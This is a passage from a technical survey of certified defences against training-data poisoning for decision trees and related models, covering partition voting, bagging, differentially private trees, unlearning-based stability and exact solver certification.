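For example, if 700 of 1,000 trees vote "white" and 300 vote "black", the lead is 400. The label withstands 199 changes, but 200 could tie the vote.

Altering a record counts as deleting it and adding another, so it can affect two parts. For flipped labels, Levine and Feizi have a separate version in which each model is trained on the features of all records but the labels from only one part, so a flip affects one vote.

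Levine and Feizi used image classifiers as the voting models and certified at least half of the MNIST test images against more than 500 added images, or over 0.8% of the training set. On CIFAR-10, they certified at least half of the test images against only nine added images.

The method does not depend on how the models learn, but each model trains on very little data. Even if the vote is unanimous, certifying n changes requires more than 2n parts, so the average part has fewer than |T|/(2n) records. When n is 1% of |T|, that is fewer than 50 records per model on average, however large the dataset is, and when n is 0.1%, the limit is 500.

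This limit may apply more widely. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if accurate prediction requires m clean records, a training set of |T| records can tolerate only about |T|/m poisoned ones. If the conjecture is true, voting among models trained on disjoint parts of the training set is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided those models need as little data as possible to predict accurately.

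*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) refines the method by splitting the data into kd smaller parts, copying each part to d of kd training sets, and taking a vote among the kd resulting models. One record then affects at most d of the kd votes, the same share as one vote in k. But the attacker has less choice over which votes to affect, because each part helps train a fixed group of models, some of which may already vote against the winning class.

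Trees work well as voting models. In *Differentially-Private Decision Trees and Provable Robustness to Data Poisoning*, Vos and colleagues built a voting ensemble of 1,000 trees of depth 4. They report strong guarantees but point out that the ensemble is no longer interpretable, as a single tree of that depth would be.

In principle, abstract interpretation could strengthen the vote's guarantee. The basic argument assumes that one poisoned record can change a tree's vote. If Antidote certified each of the 700 winning trees against one added record, an attacker would need at least two records to change each vote. The majority of 700 to 300 would then withstand 399 added records instead of 199.

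### Bagging, ordinary forests and boosted trees

In bagging, each model trains on its own random sample of the data, and the samples can overlap. Suppose an attacker flips 10 labels in a dataset of 1,000 records, and each model draws 50 records with replacement. A sample misses all ten flipped records with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5%. The attacker can therefore affect at most 39.5% of the votes over all possible samples. With two classes, the predicted label is safe if more than 50% + 39.5% = 89.5% of those votes agree.

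The next table compares this calculation with disjoint parts of the same size, assuming that each flip affects only one part.

| Records per model | Votes at risk, disjoint parts | Votes at risk, bagging | Majority needed, disjoint parts | Majority needed, bagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 63.4% | none is enough | none is enough |
| 50 | 50% | 39.5% | none is enough | above 89.5% |
| 20 | 20% | 18.2% | above 70% | above 68.2% |
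| 10 | 10% | 9.6% | above 60% | above 59.6% |

Bagging puts fewer votes at risk than splitting the training set into disjoint parts, because several flipped records can end up in the same sample, whereas an attacker can place each one in a different disjoint part. But bagging's guarantee is only probabilistic, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes. The user can't train a model on every possible sample and has to estimate the vote from a limited number of models.

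Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, combine bagging with random noise in the features, the labels and the test input. Their certificates can account for how far an attacker can alter each record and can cover changes to the test input, such as a backdoor trigger. The certificates assume the attacker can alter existing records but not add or delete any.

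An ordinary random forest also takes a vote, but each tree usually draws as many records as the training set contains, with replacement. Each tree has about a 37% chance of missing any given record, so a single poisoned record can reach about 63% of the trees. Because that is a majority, the voting argument cannot certify anything. If each tree drew only 10% of the records, without replacement, one poisoned record would reach 10% of the trees, six would reach 47% and seven 52%. Even a unanimous vote could then be certified against at most six altered records, regardless of dataset size.

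A tool could instead analyse each tree in the forest separately and count the certified votes. The rule that assigns records to trees would have to treat each record independently, as the hash function does, and the tool would have to analyse each tree against the full poisoning budget. But forests often use deep trees with only a few records per leaf, which are the hardest to certify.

Boosted trees are harder still because each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, so changing one record in the first tree can affect every later tree. For this reason, Calzavara and colleagues could not readily extend Timber to boosting. Voting over disjoint parts of the training data still works if a separate boosted model is trained on each part, but the guarantee applies to the vote and not to a single boosted model trained on all the data.

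Recent overviews list no tool that certifies an ordinary random forest or boosted model against poisoning. In early 2025, Calzavara and colleagues knew of no robust training method designed for tree ensembles, although they mentioned general-purpose defences and algorithms that verify decision trees. Rose and Oprea's 2026 list of certified defences for particular learners includes only Antidote for decision trees. A suitable tool may still exist, since such lists can miss work.

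### Trees trained with random noise

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can influence a learner. The learner makes some of its choices at random, and changing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. A smaller ε means more noise and more privacy. If n records change, the factor is at most e^(nε), which also limits the effect of poisoning.

PrivaTree, the private tree learner by Vos and colleagues, divides each numerical feature into ten bins and considers only thresholds between bins. It picks a split at random in a way that favours low Gini impurity, and it chooses the leaf labels similarly. The guarantee against n added or removed records is

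expected accuracy after poisoning ≥ e^(−nε) × expected accuracy before.

The table shows what this means for MagicTelescope, one of their test datasets, with trees of depth 4.

| Learner | Accuracy, no poisoning | Guaranteed at 0.1% | At 0.5% | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tree | 78.1% | – | – | – |
| PrivaTree, ε = 0.1 | 65.4% | 24.1% | 0.3% | 0% |
| PrivaTree, ε = 0.01 | 58.5% | 52.9% | 34.4% | 20.1% |

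These guarantees are weak. The dataset has two classes of equal size, so random guessing would get 50% right whatever the attacker did. On the 16 numerical datasets for which Vos and colleagues give figures, the guarantee for 0.1% poisoning exceeds 50% on only three, and the highest is 52.9%. Large datasets have the weakest guarantees because the formula depends on the number of poisoned records, not their share of the dataset.

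Vos and colleagues could have used the same property to get a better guarantee for accurate trees. The expected error rate, like any other expected loss, can grow by a factor of at most e^(nε). On zeros and ones from MNIST, PrivaTree with ε = 0.1 has an accuracy of 95.1%, so its error rate is 4.9%. If 11 of the 11,200 training images (about 0.1%) are poisoned, the published formula guarantees an accuracy of 31.7%, while the bound on the error rate guarantees 1 − e^1.1 × 0.049, or 85.3%.

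Vos and colleagues also tried a backdoor attack on these digits. They copied zeros, added a small mark in the corner, labelled the copies as ones and put them in the training set. With 0.01% of the training data poisoned, which is about one image, ordinary trees classified almost all marked zeros as ones. The private trees classified fewer than 20% of them as ones on average, even with 1% poisoned. However, the private trees were less accurate on clean data, with 95.1% accuracy at ε = 0.1 and 77.7% at ε = 0.01, compared with 99.6% for ordinary trees.

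Unlike an ensemble, a private tree is a single tree that people can read. But Vos and colleagues report that PrivaTree with ε = 0.1 has an average accuracy of 64.9% across all their datasets, compared with 76.2% for ordinary trees.

The guarantee is also an average over test inputs and the learner's random choices, so it does not certify any particular prediction. Privacy does limit how much the label probabilities for an individual input can change. Suppose a private learner with ε = 0.01 gives x the label "white" 90% of the time. After 50 changes to the data, the probability of any other label is at most 0.1 × e^0.5, or about 16%. "White" remains the most likely label, but a single trained tree could still give a different one. Antidote's certificates do not depend on chance, and obtaining them does not reduce the learner's accuracy.

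### Splits that deletions cannot change

Schelter and colleagues introduced a stability measure in 2021 as part of HedgeCut, a tree ensemble that can quickly "unlearn" a person's data. HedgeCut builds on extremely randomized trees, which choose among randomly generated splits. According to *Machine Unlearning* (2023), it uses the measure during training to separate robust splits, which a small number of deletions cannot change, from non-robust ones. When asked to delete a record, HedgeCut keeps the robust splits and updates only the statistics. For non-robust splits, it stores alternative subtrees in advance and switches to one if the deletion makes it the better choice.

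Like Disjuncts, HedgeCut keeps several possible splits in separate cases. But HedgeCut checks whether a rival can overtake the chosen split, while Antidote compares separate score ranges for each split. In the 13-point example with n = 2, an exact comparison would confirm that no rival can beat x ≤ 10, whereas Antidote's published rules keep all twelve splits.

A stability test like this could provide certificates. If no choice of n deletions can change any split on an input's path, and the majority in its leaf leads by more than n, the label is robust. The test would have to be sound, though, because wrongly treating a split as robust could produce a false proof. In HedgeCut, the same mistake may make the updated model differ somewhat from a retrained one. The test also cannot certify a label that stays the same even though a split can change, but disjuncts can handle that case.

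Random splits make stability easier to achieve, since a split chosen from fewer candidates is less likely to change. Brophy and Lowd (2020), in *Machine Unlearning for Random Forests*, go further and choose the splits in the upper levels of their trees entirely at random, searching for the best split only in the lower levels. Deleting records from their forests gives exactly the same model as retraining without those records, with much less work. This could speed up the search for counterexamples, because a program could delete a group of records, check the label and move on to the next group without retraining everything. *FUTURE* lists similar deletion methods for boosted trees.

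### Exact answers from solvers

For some other models, researchers can now calculate the effect of poisoning exactly. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) describes the attack, training and the final test in a single optimization problem. Each training record has a variable that is 1 if the attacker alters the record and 0 otherwise, and these variables sum to at most n. Further constraints reproduce every step of gradient-based training, the usual method for neural networks, in which the learner repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to reduce its error.

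A solver then looks for the values that do the most damage. If it finishes, it returns the worst attack within the budget and a proof that no other is worse, so the upper and lower bounds on the damage are equal. Sosnin and colleagues achieved this only for small linear models. Their guarantees also assume fixed initial weights and a fixed order of the training data. Earlier methods, including their own, bound each training step separately. They work on larger models but, like Antidote, are sound and incomplete.

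*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* uses a solver to find the fewest label changes after which some linear classifier fits the training labels and gives a chosen input the label the attacker wants. For one handwritten zero, changing two of the thousands of training labels was enough to allow such a classifier that labels it a four.

Exact solutions are feasible only for small datasets, so the same work divides larger ones into parts, solves each part and adds up the results. The sum is a valid lower bound, because a classifier that meets the conditions on the whole dataset also meets them on each part. This method does not work for greedy tree learners, because it tests whether any suitable classifier exists, whereas a tree learner returns a particular tree, which may differ between the whole dataset and its parts.

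The larger optimization problem could be adapted to trees. Unlike neural networks, CART-style learners have no random initial weights, and a shallow tree involves only a few choices. The following sketch is for added points and two classes, and does not come from any of these papers. Take one possible path through the tree, with a fixed predicate at each level, and give every training record a variable that is 1 if the record is missing. The path determines which records can reach each node, so the class counts there are sums of these variables. If w white and b black points remain in a part, its contribution u to the score satisfies

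u · (w + b) = 2wb.

This is a quadratic constraint, the same kind that Sosnin and colleagues give their solver. Further constraints require each predicate on the path to score at least as well as the other candidates, and the final majority label to differ from the original label or tie with it. Any solution is a counterexample to robustness. If no path has a solution, including paths on which the learner stops early, the label is robust.

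The difficulty is the size of the problem. MNIST-1-7-Binary has 784 predicates, so at depth 2 there are over 600,000 paths, each with 13,007 variables and hundreds of rival splits at each level. Solving even one path could take too long. Running Antidote first could reduce the number of paths, because the solver would then need to examine only the cases in Disjuncts that fail the final test.
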